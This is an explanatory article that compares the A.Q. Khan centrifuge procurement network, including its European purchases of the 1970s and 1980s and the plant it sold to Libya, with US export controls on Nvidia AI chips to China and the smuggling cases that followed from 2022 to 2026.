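# Illicit procurement networks, from A.Q. Khan's centrifuge trade to the smuggling of AI chips

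## Supplier controls and the networks that evade them

An illicit procurement network is a group of buyers, brokers, makers and shippers who together obtain controlled goods for a user who could not buy them openly. The best known formed around Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer who from the mid-1970s bought parts in Europe for his country's uranium-enrichment plants. Later, with several of the same suppliers, he sold such parts to other governments, until the trade came to light in 2003. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports to China of the most powerful processors for artificial intelligence (AI), most of them from the American company Nvidia, and American prosecutors have charged brokers and companies with sending them there without a licence. The centrifuge and chip cases are comparable because in both, a government that has no power over the foreign user regulates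 the seller instead.

### From the list to the penalty

A supplier control begins with a list in which officials describe each item by technical features, such as the strength of an alloy or the speed of a chip. Exporters have to compare their products with these descriptions. Many listed items are dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. No list names everything a weapons programme could use, so many governments add a catch-all control, which requires a licence for unlisted goods when the exporter knows or suspects a forbidden use.

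An exporter of a listed item applies for a licence, stating the goods, quantity, buyer and destination. Officials approve the application, refuse it or attach conditions, and they often announce their review policy in advance. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless the applicant gives a strong reason to approve, while under case-by-case review they presume neither approval nor denial.

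The decision depends largely on the end user, the person or body that will use the goods, who may not be the buyer on the invoice. The exporter usually obtains an end-user statement, a written declaration of who will use the goods, where and for what. Officials compare the names with intelligence and with lists of restricted parties. Sellers also have to watch for red flags, features of an order that should make them ask questions before shipping, such as a trading company with no evident use for the product or a customer who declines the usual installation and training.

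When the goods then reach customs, the exporter or a freight agent files a declaration. Officers compare it with the licence, if there is one, and open a small share of the boxes. Interdiction, which is stopping, searching or seizing a shipment in transit, can happen here or at a later port. Finally, violators whom investigators can identify and courts can reach can face fines, prison sentences and bans on further exports.

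A false buyer defeats this procedure at the end-user check. A front company poses as the real buyer to hide another. A shell company, which has little or no business, staff or assets of its own, can serve as a front. Officials who screen the name on the application may find nothing against it because the company is new. A false description can get goods past the list and customs. If the exporter passes off a listed item as an unlisted one, nobody applies for a licence. The customs officer then sees consistent papers and goods that only a specialist could tell from those declared.

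The use of a third country is harder to recognize as illicit because transshipment, sending goods through a third country on the way to their final destination, is an ordinary part of trade. Diversion is the movement of goods to a user or country other than the one declared or licensed. The exporter's government sees only a lawful sale to a distributor in a friendly country. The goods then leave from another port, under another country's law, and the original seller may not know. Penalties are a weak deterrent because they come after the goods have arrived, and a broker who stays where no court will extradite him risks little more than losing a company that was cheap to register.

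Officials occasionally open a box, but at nearly every step they depend on information that the parties to the sale supply. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that the American controls on chips presuppose that someone can verify the end use after the sale and detect diversion through third countries, but provide no means of doing either. Controls on vacuum pumps had the same gap. Governments have to get the missing information from intelligence, visits to the buyer's premises and tips from suppliers who noticed something odd.

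### Centrifuges and their parts

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, an isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 per cent, and weapons typically need about 90. A gas centrifuge separates uranium isotopes by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas at high speed in a thin-walled cylinder, which turns in a vacuum. The slightly heavier molecules, which contain uranium-238, drift towards the wall, and the machine draws off one stream richer in uranium-235 and one poorer. Because the gain from a single machine is tiny, engineers connect centrifuges in cascades, in which each stage feeds the next, and an enrichment plant needs thousands of machines. The same type of centrifuge can produce reactor fuel or weapon material.

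A centrifuge plant's rotors and bearings are specialised, but much of its other equipment has ordinary industrial uses. The plant needs motors and the frequency converters that supply them with current, vacuum pumps, valves, pressure gauges, piping, strong aluminium or steel, and machine tools to shape the metal. Aircraft makers use the same alloys, textile machinery runs on frequency converters, and chip factories and food processors buy vacuum equipment. A salesman who receives an order for one of these items has no reason to suspect uranium enrichment unless the specification or quantity is unusual, and a careful buyer can hide the quantity by splitting the order among several firms.

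### AI chips and servers

An AI chip is a processor for training and running AI models. Most of those in the smuggling cases are Nvidia's data-centre graphics processing units (GPUs), usually sold inside servers. The central operation in modern AI is multiplying large tables of numbers, and a GPU does many of these multiplications at once. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) describes a GPU as a collection of parallel units, each with many small cores, including "tensor cores" built for this arithmetic. A first-generation tensor core, from 2017, could multiply two four-by-four tables and add a third in one clock cycle, a total of 64 multiply-and-add steps. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory supply the cores with data. An AI server commonly holds eight such chips, together with ordinary processors, network cards, power supplies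 and cooling.

One server is of limited use to a developer of large models. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. An Nvidia H200 chip performs at most about 10^15 sixteen-bit operations a second. At 40 per cent of that rate, 10^25 operations would take one chip nearly 800 years and ten thousand chips about a month. The chips must also constantly exchange intermediate results, so developers want them close together and connected by fast links.

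Centrifuge programmes and buyers of AI servers both need thousands of units. A centrifuge programme has to collect many kinds of part and make them work together, so one missing part can hold up the whole plant. A buyer of AI servers wants many copies of one finished product, which has a large lawful market. If a shipment is seized, the buyer loses only the computing power in it.

### The nuclear lists

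Article III.2 of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, bars parties from supplying nuclear material, or equipment "especially designed or prepared" for processing, using or producing it, to any state without nuclear weapons unless the material is under safeguards. Safeguards are the accounting and inspections of the International Atomic Energy Agency. The treaty does not define "especially designed or prepared", so in 1971 a group of supplier states began meeting in Vienna under the Swiss official Claude Zangger to settle what the phrase covers. In 1974 the Zangger Committee published its trigger list, named because exporting anything on it triggers the requirement for safeguards. The committee did not itemise centrifuge parts until 1984.

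India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters, including France, which was then outside the NPT, responded by forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). In 1978 they published guidelines with their own trigger list. The NSG added a second list in 1992, after inspectors in Iraq had found how far a weapons programme could get with ordinary industrial equipment. It covers dual-use goods such as frequency converters, strong alloys, vacuum equipment and machine tools. Neither group therefore had a list of such goods for roughly the first seventeen years of Khan's buying.

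Each group's members agree on its lists by consensus and write them into their own export laws; the NSG has nearly fifty member governments. The guidelines are politically but not legally binding, and neither group issues licences or searches ships itself. UN Security Council Resolution 1540 has obliged all states since 2004 to have export control laws. The Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI), a political commitment among states since 2003, covers the interdiction of shipments related to weapons of mass destruction that get past those laws.

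### The chip rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces American controls on dual-use exports, including chips. Its Entity List names foreign parties to whom exports need a licence, which BIS usually refuses. BIS began adding Chinese supercomputer organisations to that list in 2015. In October 2022, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) restricted goods by type. It created one control-list entry for high-performance chips and another for computers that contain them, required a licence to export either to China, and set a presumption of denial. It also claimed authority over certain chips made abroad with American technology.

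Under such a rule, the exporter needs a licence no matter who the Chinese customer is. BIS gave a reason for this kind of control when it defended similar limits on American help to Chinese chip factories. It said that China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which joins civilian and military research, makes it hard to tell which goods are for a forbidden use.

Nvidia then designed versions of its chips for China that fell just under the 2022 limits, which was legal, and a year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed the limits to catch them. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) also dealt with diversion. It extended the licence requirement to more countries, bringing the total to about 40, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Exporters also needed a licence to supply any company, anywhere, whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in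 China or another country under a US arms embargo, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore faced the same restriction as its parent. BIS added five red flags, and created separate classification codes for products that contain the chips. The codes were meant to make these products easier to spot in the customs filings that exporters must make for every listed shipment to China, whatever its value, but a shipment with a falsely declared destination does not appear in those filings as bound for China.

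The Biden administration's last step, in January 2025, was a worldwide licensing scheme called the AI Diffusion Rule. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the scheme. In November 2026, BIS issued a rule that formally withdrew most of it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The new rule also requires licences for chips going to data centres abroad that provide large amounts of computing to Chinese companies.

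US policy on China changed on 8 December 2025, when President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 there in exchange for a 25 per cent fee to the US government, according to a legal analysis on JD Supra. On the same day, the Justice Department made public Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation into the smuggling of Nvidia chips to China, according to The Wire China.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the decision into law on 15 January 2026. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved chips from presumption of denial to case-by-case review if their memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second and their "total processing performance" is below 21,000. Total processing performance is essentially trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. Nvidia's H200 comes to about 15,800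 (989 × 16). The B200, from the next generation, comes to about 36,000 and stays under presumption of denial.

The applicant must certify, among other things, that American customers will not wait longer for their orders, that shipments to China and Macau will not exceed half of those to US customers, that an independent laboratory in the United States will test samples, and that the buyer will screen its own remote users. The easing covers only exports from the United States, so a reseller that wants to send an H200 to China from a third country still faces a presumption of denial.

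These conditions rely heavily on the declared end user, which a false buyer misrepresents. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, doubt that anyone can verify the end user inside China, where buyers can redirect chips after import and shell companies can hide the beneficiary. The New York Times found an empty building at the address of one approved buyer, New Matrix, according to Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities*. Two analysts told the newspaper that the company may be a front for firms associated with a private equity company under US restrictions. These press reports raise a suspicion but do not prove that chips were diverted.

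In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary who heads BIS, told Congress that H200 exports to China had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). But in the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper-generation chips to China, a figure that may include more than the H200, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). On 17 November the company announced that it was no longer shipping them, without giving a reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

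Beijing may be part of the explanation. Reuters reported, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, that Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers but that some 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong because China had withheld permission for large-scale imports. That count is hard to reconcile with the $2.4 billion figure, which would come to $4,000 per chip, a fraction of the price of an H200. Either Nvidia had booked most of that stock in other quarters or not at all, or the count is too high. At the end of November 2026, an exporter could still apply for a licence to sell H200s to China, stronger chips still faced a presumption of denial, and Nvidia was shipping no licensed Hopper chips there.

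### A treaty norm and one state's law

Nuclear supply controls rest on a treaty that nearly every state has joined and on many supplier governments, each of which enforces the control lists under its own law, as a German prosecutor does in a centrifuge case. The chip controls rest mainly on US law, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies to goods far outside American territory. In 2022 BIS called its control "unilateral" and committed to replacing it if a multilateral export-control group adopted its own.

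The difference matters most in transit ports. A customs officer who finds centrifuge rotors bound for a secret programme can act on her government's international obligations. If she finds Nvidia servers bound for China, she may have no local offence to pursue unless the papers are false or her government has its own rule against such shipments.

American law has one advantage that no single nuclear supplier had. Nvidia dominates the market, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures the H200 for it, so a rule that binds a few firms covers most of the supply at the first sale. The NPT never bound every country, and Pakistan, which has not joined, broke no promise under it by buying centrifuge parts. But no treaty at all forbids China to own AI chips, and the United States can change its rule alone. In November 2025 BIS would almost certainly have refused a licence to send an H200 to a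 Chinese company, and by January 2026 it could grant one, though shipping the chip there without a licence was illegal on both dates.

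## Pakistan's centrifuge purchases in Europe, 1975 to the 1980s

In 1970, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed in the Treaty of Almelo to develop gas centrifuges through a joint company, URENCO. Its Dutch branch, UCN, passed research work to FDO, an engineering firm in Amsterdam, and in 1972 FDO hired Khan, a metallurgist who had studied in Delft and Louvain. The Dutch authorities checked him only lightly, according to Time's *How another country is joining the nuclear club*. He wrote on a questionnaire that he planned to become a Dutch citizen.

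### Khan's access to the designs

Under the partners' security rules, a citizen of any other country could see confidential centrifuge information only if a joint committee of the three governments consented. Norman Lamont, a junior energy minister, told the House of Commons in December 1979 that the Dutch had never asked for that consent in Khan's case (Hansard, 1979).

*Part 1* (2021), a summary of a British file on the affair, attributes Khan's access to a misunderstanding. He received secret papers to work on although his clearance stopped at "restricted". He spent 16 days translating details of the German centrifuge that URENCO planned to build at Almelo, and he took papers home, where his wife helped with the translation. Staff saw him in the production area with a writing pad. It emerged later that he had asked colleagues to photograph centrifuge drawings for him.

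*Project Butter Factory* (Slijper, 2007), a study of the Dutch side of the trade, reports that Khan aroused suspicion at a nuclear trade fair in Basel in October 1975. FDO moved him to other work, and at the end of the year he left for Pakistan, where he wrote to former colleagues for more information. *A review of Nuclear Black Markets* (Mian, 2007) cites a 1979 Washington Post report that he had taken "lists of subcontractors and probably blueprints for the plant". The lists may have been as useful as the blueprints to Pakistan, which had little industry of its own, because URENCO's subcontractors already knew how to make the parts to the required precision.

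How much Khan took is still uncertain, partly because the Dutch government published a cleaned-up account. In its public report of February 1980, the government said investigators could not prove that he had deliberately taken secret data or given them to a foreign power, but thought it plausible that Pakistan had obtained sensitive knowledge through him and saved considerable time. The secret original, the Bos working group's *Investigative report Kahn-affair (1979)* (2005), came out only in December 2005. According to Kernenergie in Nederland's *Kamer krijgt zeer gekuiste versie van Khan-rapport*, the original linked Khan to parts of the 4M, a very advanced centrifuge that the public version left out.

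Accounts also differ on when Khan began to work for Pakistan. The British file gives no reason to think that he collected information before 1975. But Slijper repeats a report that in 1974, the year of India's nuclear test, Khan wrote twice to Prime Minister Zulfikar Ali Bhutto to offer his services.

### Buying a plant in pieces

Export rules in the 1970s, if they dealt with centrifuges at all, covered complete machines and equipment specially designed for them. Pakistan's buyers got round these rules by order splitting, which meant dividing the plant into components and ordering them from many firms, as far as possible in a form that also had ordinary uses. A preform, for example, is a roughly shaped piece that the buyer finishes himself, and it does not yet look like a centrifuge part. A buyer with the right machine tools can make the part at home instead of ordering it. Each seller saw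 one plausible order, and each government saw at most its own firms' sales.

Dutch officials told American visitors in February 1979 that Pakistani buyers had approached Dutch firms in late 1976 and early 1977, according to the US Embassy in The Hague's *US-Dutch Bilateral on Pakistan Nuclear Program* (1979). The buyers asked for rotor discs, end pieces, vacuum valves, pumps and a machine for etching bearings. They also asked for one complete centrifuge for laboratory use, a much more revealing request. The officials said that no Dutch firm had supplied any of it. The Americans, however, had information that Pakistan later got negatives for etching bearings from a Swiss company, so the Dutch refusal may only have moved the order to another country.

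The programme's purchasing arm, the Special Works Organisation, regularly bought from Dutch companies, according to Slijper. FDO was one of them. Khan arranged trips to Pakistan for its sales manager in 1976, 1977 and 1979, and the manager briefed the Dutch security service, the BVD, before and after each trip. By 1979 FDO had Pakistani orders for vacuum and measuring equipment worth 1.3 million guilders.

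Henk Slebos, a friend from Khan's student days in Delft, had worked for another URENCO subcontractor until 1976. Slebos later told a court that early in 1977 Khan had asked him to supply goods for a laboratory that would enrich fuel for a reactor in Karachi, and that he had done so regularly since.

In Switzerland, Pakistan bought high-vacuum valves and units for gasification and solidification, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Pakistan Nuclear Helpers*. The valves keep air out of the pipes and centrifuges. A gasification unit heats solid uranium hexafluoride into a gas that can enter the centrifuges, and a solidification unit freezes the gas that comes out. The entry gives no quantities or dates, so it can't be used to work out how far Swiss controls lagged behind the purchases. The Nuclear Suppliers Group did not adopt its dual-use list until 1992.

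### The steel tubes

The Dutch tube order is much better documented. Van Doorne Transmissie, a maker of vehicle transmissions in Tilburg, exported 6,200 tubes to Pakistan between 2 November 1976 and 10 September 1979, according to Slijper. The tubes were made of maraging steel, an alloy strong enough for centrifuge rotors. The Dutch parliamentary report put the number at 6,500, according to *The Khan Affair* (1980), by the US Embassy in The Hague. The difference may be the last batch of 300, which customs officers held at Schiphol airport.

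Van Doorne said that the order had come through Pakistan's embassy in Bonn. In this case the buyers split up the manufacturing as well as the purchase. Slebos took a tube to his former employer, Nico Zondag, and asked whether the firm could treat it with explosives. He told Zondag that it had something to do with ultracentrifuges and showed him construction drawings. Calorstat, a French company that also worked for UCN, eventually got the job and put a groove on the inside of the tubes. Two UCN employees found the tubes by accident when they visited Calorstat in February 1979.

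By then the Dutch authorities had known for some time. Zondag had told his story to a UCN security officer on 25 April 1977, in front of officials from the BVD and the Ministry of Economic Affairs. Slijper concludes that the ministry had known of the deal from the start. Yet at the meeting with the Americans in February 1979, its representatives said they knew of no inverters or COCOM-listed goods going to Pakistan. COCOM was the Western committee that restricted exports to Communist countries, and Dutch controls followed its list. Dutch rules did not generally require a licence for steel tubing, so the statement may have been literally true even though the tubes were being exported.

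The exports ended in September 1979, on the 10th according to Slijper and on the 19th according to Van Doorne's manager. A company spokesman said the shipping papers had not matched the contents of the cases. The manager said the firm had worked openly and realised only then that it needed a licence, but the ministry said it had warned Van Doorne orally and in writing. A ministry official told the US embassy that traders were expected to recognise possible nuclear uses themselves and apply for licences. He was in effect describing a catch-all control, but the courts had no clear rule of that kind to enforce.

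In 1984 a Dutch court acquitted Van Doorne. Several people testified that the tubes met centrifuge specifications, and Slijper reports that the company's management was convinced they were for centrifuges. The court held that the prosecution had not proved that the tubes had been developed specifically for that purpose, and under the law of the time their probable use did not matter. Customs had first stopped a shipment 34 months after the first one was sent and more than two years after Zondag's warning.

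### The Emerson inverters

Pakistan also needed inverters, the frequency converters that supply centrifuge motors with current at far above mains frequency. In 1975 its buyers approached Emerson, an American company with a factory in Swindon. British Nuclear Fuels, the British partner in URENCO, had a minute about the approach by 4 September, according to *Pages 185-186 from FCO 96/1077* (2023), a summary of a letter in the Foreign Office files. The approach came up again in October, on the margins of a URENCO security meeting, while Khan still worked at FDO. Nobody proposed further action. The model was not secret, inverters had many other uses, and URENCO's three governments did not yet regard Pakistan as a sensitive country.

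In 1976, Britain learned that Pakistan wanted inverters, ostensibly for an ordnance factory in Rawalpindi, according to a British note that Locke (1978) passed on within the US State Department in *UK Inquiry on Exports of Inverters to Pakistan*. British officials had reason to suspect they were for a centrifuge plant, but let the export go ahead because they found no power in British law to stop it.

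A German company, TEAM, bought a consignment from Emerson for Pakistan, so Emerson's immediate customer was in an allied country. India's foreign minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, told parliament in November 1978 that TEAM had made the purchase earlier that year (Rajya Sabha, 1978).

By March 1978 Emerson had a second enquiry from Pakistan, for which it was competing with an American and a West German firm. A slight change in the specification strengthened British technical experts' suspicions. London asked Washington whether the suppliers' trigger list covered inverters. Locke thought inverters fell within the spirit of the list "if not the letter", and told the British that the United States had no information on any Pakistani centrifuge work.

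Frank Allaun, a Labour member of Parliament, made the matter public on 21 July 1978 when he asked about TEAM's purchase (Hansard, 1978). The energy secretary, Tony Benn, answered that equipment "specially designed" for centrifuge plants had not been controlled at the time but now was. But the new control did not cover Emerson's inverters, which were general-purpose machines.

Emerson refused to give up the order then under way, for 12 large inverters at £1.25 million, according to *Page 130 from FCO 372113* (2023). The buyer's agent was Weargate, a Swansea company. Another Labour member, Tam Dalyell, later described Weargate in Parliament as an alleged dummy company. Lamont declined to discuss individual firms and added that exporting general-purpose goods that needed no licence was perfectly legal.

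Some in the government opposed a new control. *Page 159 from FCO 372113* (2023) summarises a letter with two objections. Officials would have to examine the end use of a common industrial product, and a British refusal might only delay Pakistan because several other countries made inverters. A technical assessment in the same file was more discouraging. According to *Pages 125-129 from FCO 372113* (2023), Pakistan already had similar inverters from the earlier contract, engineers trained to maintain them and full information on the design. It could get an ordinary electronics firm to make copies, or assemble inverters from components.

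Ministers still decided to require a licence and then refuse it, according to *Pages 59-62 from FCO 372113* (2023), and officials advised them to present the measure to Pakistan as a general one, without voicing specific suspicions. The government amended its export order on 19 October 1978, and from 9 November anyone exporting inverters with a multi-phase output between 600 and 2,000 cycles a second needed a licence. More than three years had passed since the first approach to Emerson, and about seven months since Britain consulted the United States about the second enquiry.

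Part of the second order may have been shipped before the ban, but this is disputed. The government had told Allaun that a shipment from Tilbury docks in August 1978 was an ordinary industrial power supply, unrelated to the contract. In July 1979 Allaun said that the shipment had proved relevant to Pakistan's weapons programme after all, and that a third of the order had left before the ban. Cecil Parkinson, by then the trade minister, neither confirmed nor denied this, replying that he could not account for a decision of the previous administration (Hansard, 1979).

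In February and March 1979 Britain extended its export control to inverter components. The technical assessment had predicted that this would be necessary, and Pakistani buyers did turn to components abroad. In 1980 Canadian police arrested three men in Montreal on suspicion of shipping inverter parts to Pakistan. The control covered only exports from Britain, so every other supplier country had to close the same gap under its own law.

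### What governments knew

Dalyell blamed the Dutch, who had kept quiet about Khan for four years. He argued that if they had told their partners in 1975, the British would have realised sooner why Pakistan wanted high-frequency inverters. But British officials suspected a centrifuge plant in 1976 without Dutch help, and they had no law that let them block the first order. Knowing about Khan would not have enabled them to stop it, though it might have persuaded ministers to change the rules before the second order.

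Ruud Lubbers, the Dutch economics minister in 1975 and later prime minister, had another explanation. He told Dutch radio that the CIA had asked the Netherlands to let Khan go so that the agency could follow him and learn more, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. He also said that the Americans made a similar request in 1986. American documents give the first claim little support. Locke knew of no Pakistani centrifuge work in March 1978, and the CIA and the State Department discovered the effort "belatedly" that year, according to the National Security Archive, a Washington research institute that publishes declassified records. A few intelligence officers may have been watching Khan and told nobody else. But Lubbers was speaking decades later about a failure in which his own ministry had a part.

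Richard Barlow, a former CIA analyst, remembers the 1980s differently from Lubbers. He told Slijper that Washington constantly raised Slebos and Khan with the Dutch and that the Dutch did nothing.

The standard accounts of Khan's career differ in emphasis on this point. Fitzpatrick (2007), who edited the dossier *Nuclear Black Markets* for the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London that year, described in *Understanding Clandestine Nuclear Procurement Networks* a trade that was often not explicitly illegal and exploited loopholes in export controls. David Albright, a former weapons inspector who later wrote *Peddling Peril* (2010), told Congress that for most of thirty years Khan "outfoxed" Western intelligence agencies and governments (Albright, *Nuclear Black Markets*). The official papers on the purchases of the 1970s fit Fitzpatrick's description better. The Dutch and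 the British were each warned while goods were still being shipped, but neither had a rule that clearly covered the goods.

From November 1978 Britain asked other supplier countries to control exports of inverters, and the United States began sending démarches, or formal diplomatic requests. It had sent about 300 by August 1981, according to the National Security Archive (2011). A West German diplomat assured the Americans that his country's controls were more than adequate, although Pakistan had already bought a good deal of dual-use equipment there. West Germany stopped exports of inverters only after repeated American requests.

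An American official who reviewed the campaign in 1981 judged it relatively successful against the enrichment programme. It had stopped shipments of centrifuge rotors from Switzerland and bellows (the flexible joints between rotor sections) from France, though 1,000 bellows got through. His standard for success was modest, since the campaign aimed only to delay Pakistan by forcing it to make things for itself. By December 1978 the CIA was already warning that Pakistan might obtain the main parts it still lacked.

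Washington also had other interests in Pakistan. The Carter administration worried about the country's stability, and after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan at the end of 1979, the United States needed Pakistan as an ally.

The purchases continued in the 1980s. Middlemen such as Slebos probably became more important, because the open route through Dutch companies had largely closed. In October 1985 Slebos applied to export 10,000 steel balls, which he described as bicycle parts. They were 4 millimetres across, the size used in UCN's centrifuges. Early in 1986 the Ministry of Economic Affairs proposed adding such balls to the control list, but for unknown reasons they were missing from the next revision.

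The Dutch also refused him a licence for a Japanese lathe. The end-user statement named a fertiliser company in Rawalpindi, which officials believed was buying for the nuclear programme. His lawyer told the court that the same company had bought two identical lathes directly from Japan a few months later. The court rejected the appeal in October 1986. If the lawyer was right, the refusal had hardly hindered Pakistan.

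### The case against Khan

In February 1981 the Dutch authorities announced a criminal investigation of Khan, but they issued no arrest warrant because Pakistan would not have extradited him. In 1983 a court sentenced him in his absence to four years in prison. According to Kernenergie in Nederland, an appeal court cleared him of nuclear espionage because prosecutors had not properly served him with the summons, so the appeal did not settle whether he had spied. The Amsterdam courts later lost his criminal file. Stop Wapenhandel's *WOB* lists, among released documents, a November 2005 report by the Dutch archive inspectorate on the file's disappearance.

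## The centrifuge plant sold to Libya

By the mid-1980s Pakistan had centrifuge drawings, working machines and foreign suppliers who knew how to make the parts. Khan could sell the same goods to another government with little change to the operation. Albright and Hinderstein, in *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks* (2005), describe an import operation that gradually became an export business, partly for profit and partly to give its foreign collaborators more work. They think pan-Islamism and hostility to Western nuclear controls also drove Khan. Technical articles he published in the late 1980s may have served as advertising.

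Pakistan also had old centrifuges to spare. Its first model, the P1, has an aluminium rotor. Its successor, the P2, has a rotor made of maraging steel, which is stronger and lets the rotor spin faster, so each machine enriches more uranium. A country with no centrifuges would still pay for used P1s.

### The other customers

Iran was the first major customer. Albright and Hinderstein date Khan's help to 1987 and think Iran would probably not have learned to enrich uranium without it. B.S.A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai who helped run the trade and had residency in Malaysia, told the police there about a later sale. According to their *Press Release by Inspector General of Police* (2004), Khan asked him in 1994 or 1995 to send Iran two containers of used centrifuges from Pakistan. Tahir moved them through Dubai on an Iranian merchant ship. The Iranians paid about $3 million in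 cash, delivered in two briefcases to the apartment Khan used in Dubai. The Malaysian factory did not open until 2001, although a Reuters story in Dawn, *Malaysia silent on fate of middleman* (2004), described the goods as made in Malaysia. Iran received 500 P1 centrifuges in the mid-1990s, which could have produced about a quarter of a bomb's worth of weapons-grade uranium a year.

There is much less evidence about North Korea. Albright and Hinderstein believe it received at least centrifuge designs, a few sample machines and lists of potential suppliers. Khan confessed in February 2004 to selling technology there, but Pakistan did not let foreign investigators question him in person. North Korea denied at the time that it had a centrifuge programme. In 2010 it showed American visitors a centrifuge plant, but that does not establish how much of it came from Khan.

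Khan also made an offer to Iraq in late 1990, after the United Nations had imposed an embargo on the country. Iraqi officials suspected a trap because Pakistan was an American ally. They asked for a sample and later told inspectors that they had never received one.

### What Libya ordered and what arrived

Libya at first turned down Khan's offer of centrifuge technology. Khan made the offer to a senior Libyan official in January 1984, but the official thought the technology too demanding for the country, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) report *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2008). The IAEA pieced together the dealings from Libyan statements, shipping papers and interviews with members of the network.

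New meetings between 1989 and January 1991 led to an agreement, and Libya received some drawings and components for the P1 centrifuge. The Libyans felt they had overpaid. The UN embargo on Libya in 1992 halted the deal, and much of the equipment stayed in storage in Dubai. Iranian scientists told the IAEA they had seen and received some of it, so the network seems to have sold Iran goods meant for Libya.

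Libya renewed contact in 1995. In 1997 it received 20 assembled P1s and most of the components for 200 more, but not their rotors or magnets. It began to install cascades of 9, 19 and 64 machines in late 2000. None was complete in April 2002, when Libya moved the equipment for security reasons.

After two sample P2 centrifuges arrived in September 2000, Libya ordered 5,000 more and later raised the number to 10,000. It also ordered the equipment to run them, including stations for feeding and withdrawing the gas, vacuum equipment, piping and drive systems. Albright and Hinderstein estimate that each P2 has roughly a hundred different components, so the order came to about a million parts. The finished plant could have produced enough highly enriched uranium for about ten weapons a year.

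Besides centrifuges, the network supplied Libya with a workshop for making centrifuge parts, called Project 1001, and, in late 2001 or early 2002, documents on how to design and build a nuclear weapon. It also supplied about 2 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride, after discussions about supplying 20. IAEA samples showed that the uranium was natural and depleted, although the Malaysian police called it enriched.

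P2 components began to arrive in large quantities in December 2002. IAEA inspectors found them in January 2004, still in unopened boxes, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement of the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2004). They included no rotating parts. Libyan engineers had seen a complete set of supporting equipment for the 10,000 machines during a training visit to another African country, but the equipment never reached Libya.

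Libya had therefore received many of the simpler parts and none of the most difficult ones, apart from those in the two samples. Albright and Hinderstein thought Libya could have assembled the plant in about four or five years with the network's help. But Libya would have needed a source of steel rotors, and the only workshop known to have tried making them had failed.

Some components that Libya had ordered were missing. In June 2004, a State Department official offered three explanations, according to the Arms Control Association: Khan's suppliers had cheated the Libyans, the goods had gone back to the sender, or somebody else had them. The third was the most worrying because it would have meant another customer.

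The price is also uncertain. Saif Qadhafi, a son of the Libyan leader, said that Libya had spent roughly $40 million on its nuclear programme, according to NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear threats. Western officials said that Libya had paid Pakistani scientists alone as much as $100 million. The two figures cannot both be right, since the payments would exceed the cost of the whole programme. Libya gave the IAEA details of its payments, but the agency did not include a total in its 2008 report.

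### Who supplied what

The IAEA listed 13 countries from which companies or individuals had supplied goods for the P2 order. The know-how came from one source, and intermediaries had firms elsewhere do the manufacturing. Libya held full sets of drawings for both centrifuge designs on two compact discs, which worried the IAEA in 2008 because electronic files are easy to copy and pass on.

Much of the detail about individuals comes from the Malaysian police's account of what Tahir told them. His claims about other people are allegations, and he had an obvious interest in spreading the blame. But South African prosecutors evidently thought him useful, because the source notes to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Libya* (2010) list a later statement of his, from June 2006, as an annex to a plea agreement.

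Tahir ran SMB Group, a family firm in Dubai that dealt in computers. He met Khan after 1985, when he won contracts to sell air-conditioning equipment to Khan's laboratory. He went with Khan to meetings with the Libyans in Istanbul, Casablanca and Dubai, ordered parts and arranged their shipment. Washington called him Khan's deputy. Tahir said the network was loose and had neither a head nor a deputy. Albright and Hinderstein report that others identified him as its chief organiser and "money man". Even a loose network could depend on him, since its independent suppliers all needed somebody to pay them and forward their goods.

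Workshops sent centrifuge parts to Dubai under false end-user statements, according to Albright and Hinderstein, and the network repacked them there for Libya.

In Turkey, workshops imported subcomponents from Europe and assembled motors, power supplies and ring magnets. Tahir said that one Turkish supplier, Gunas Jireh, who had once worked for Siemens, provided aluminium castings and a dynamo, and that another, Selim Alguadis, provided electrical cabinets and voltage regulators. The police wrote that some of the network's suppliers were believed to know that the parts could be for centrifuges, while others did not, but the police did not say which group these two men were in.

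The South African firm Tradefin Engineering built the equipment for feeding uranium hexafluoride into the centrifuges and withdrawing it. It also tried and failed to make the steel rotors. Its owner, Johan Meyer, admitted to prosecutors that he knew the goods were for a uranium-enrichment plant. The supporting equipment that the Libyans had seen in an unnamed African country was probably Tradefin's.

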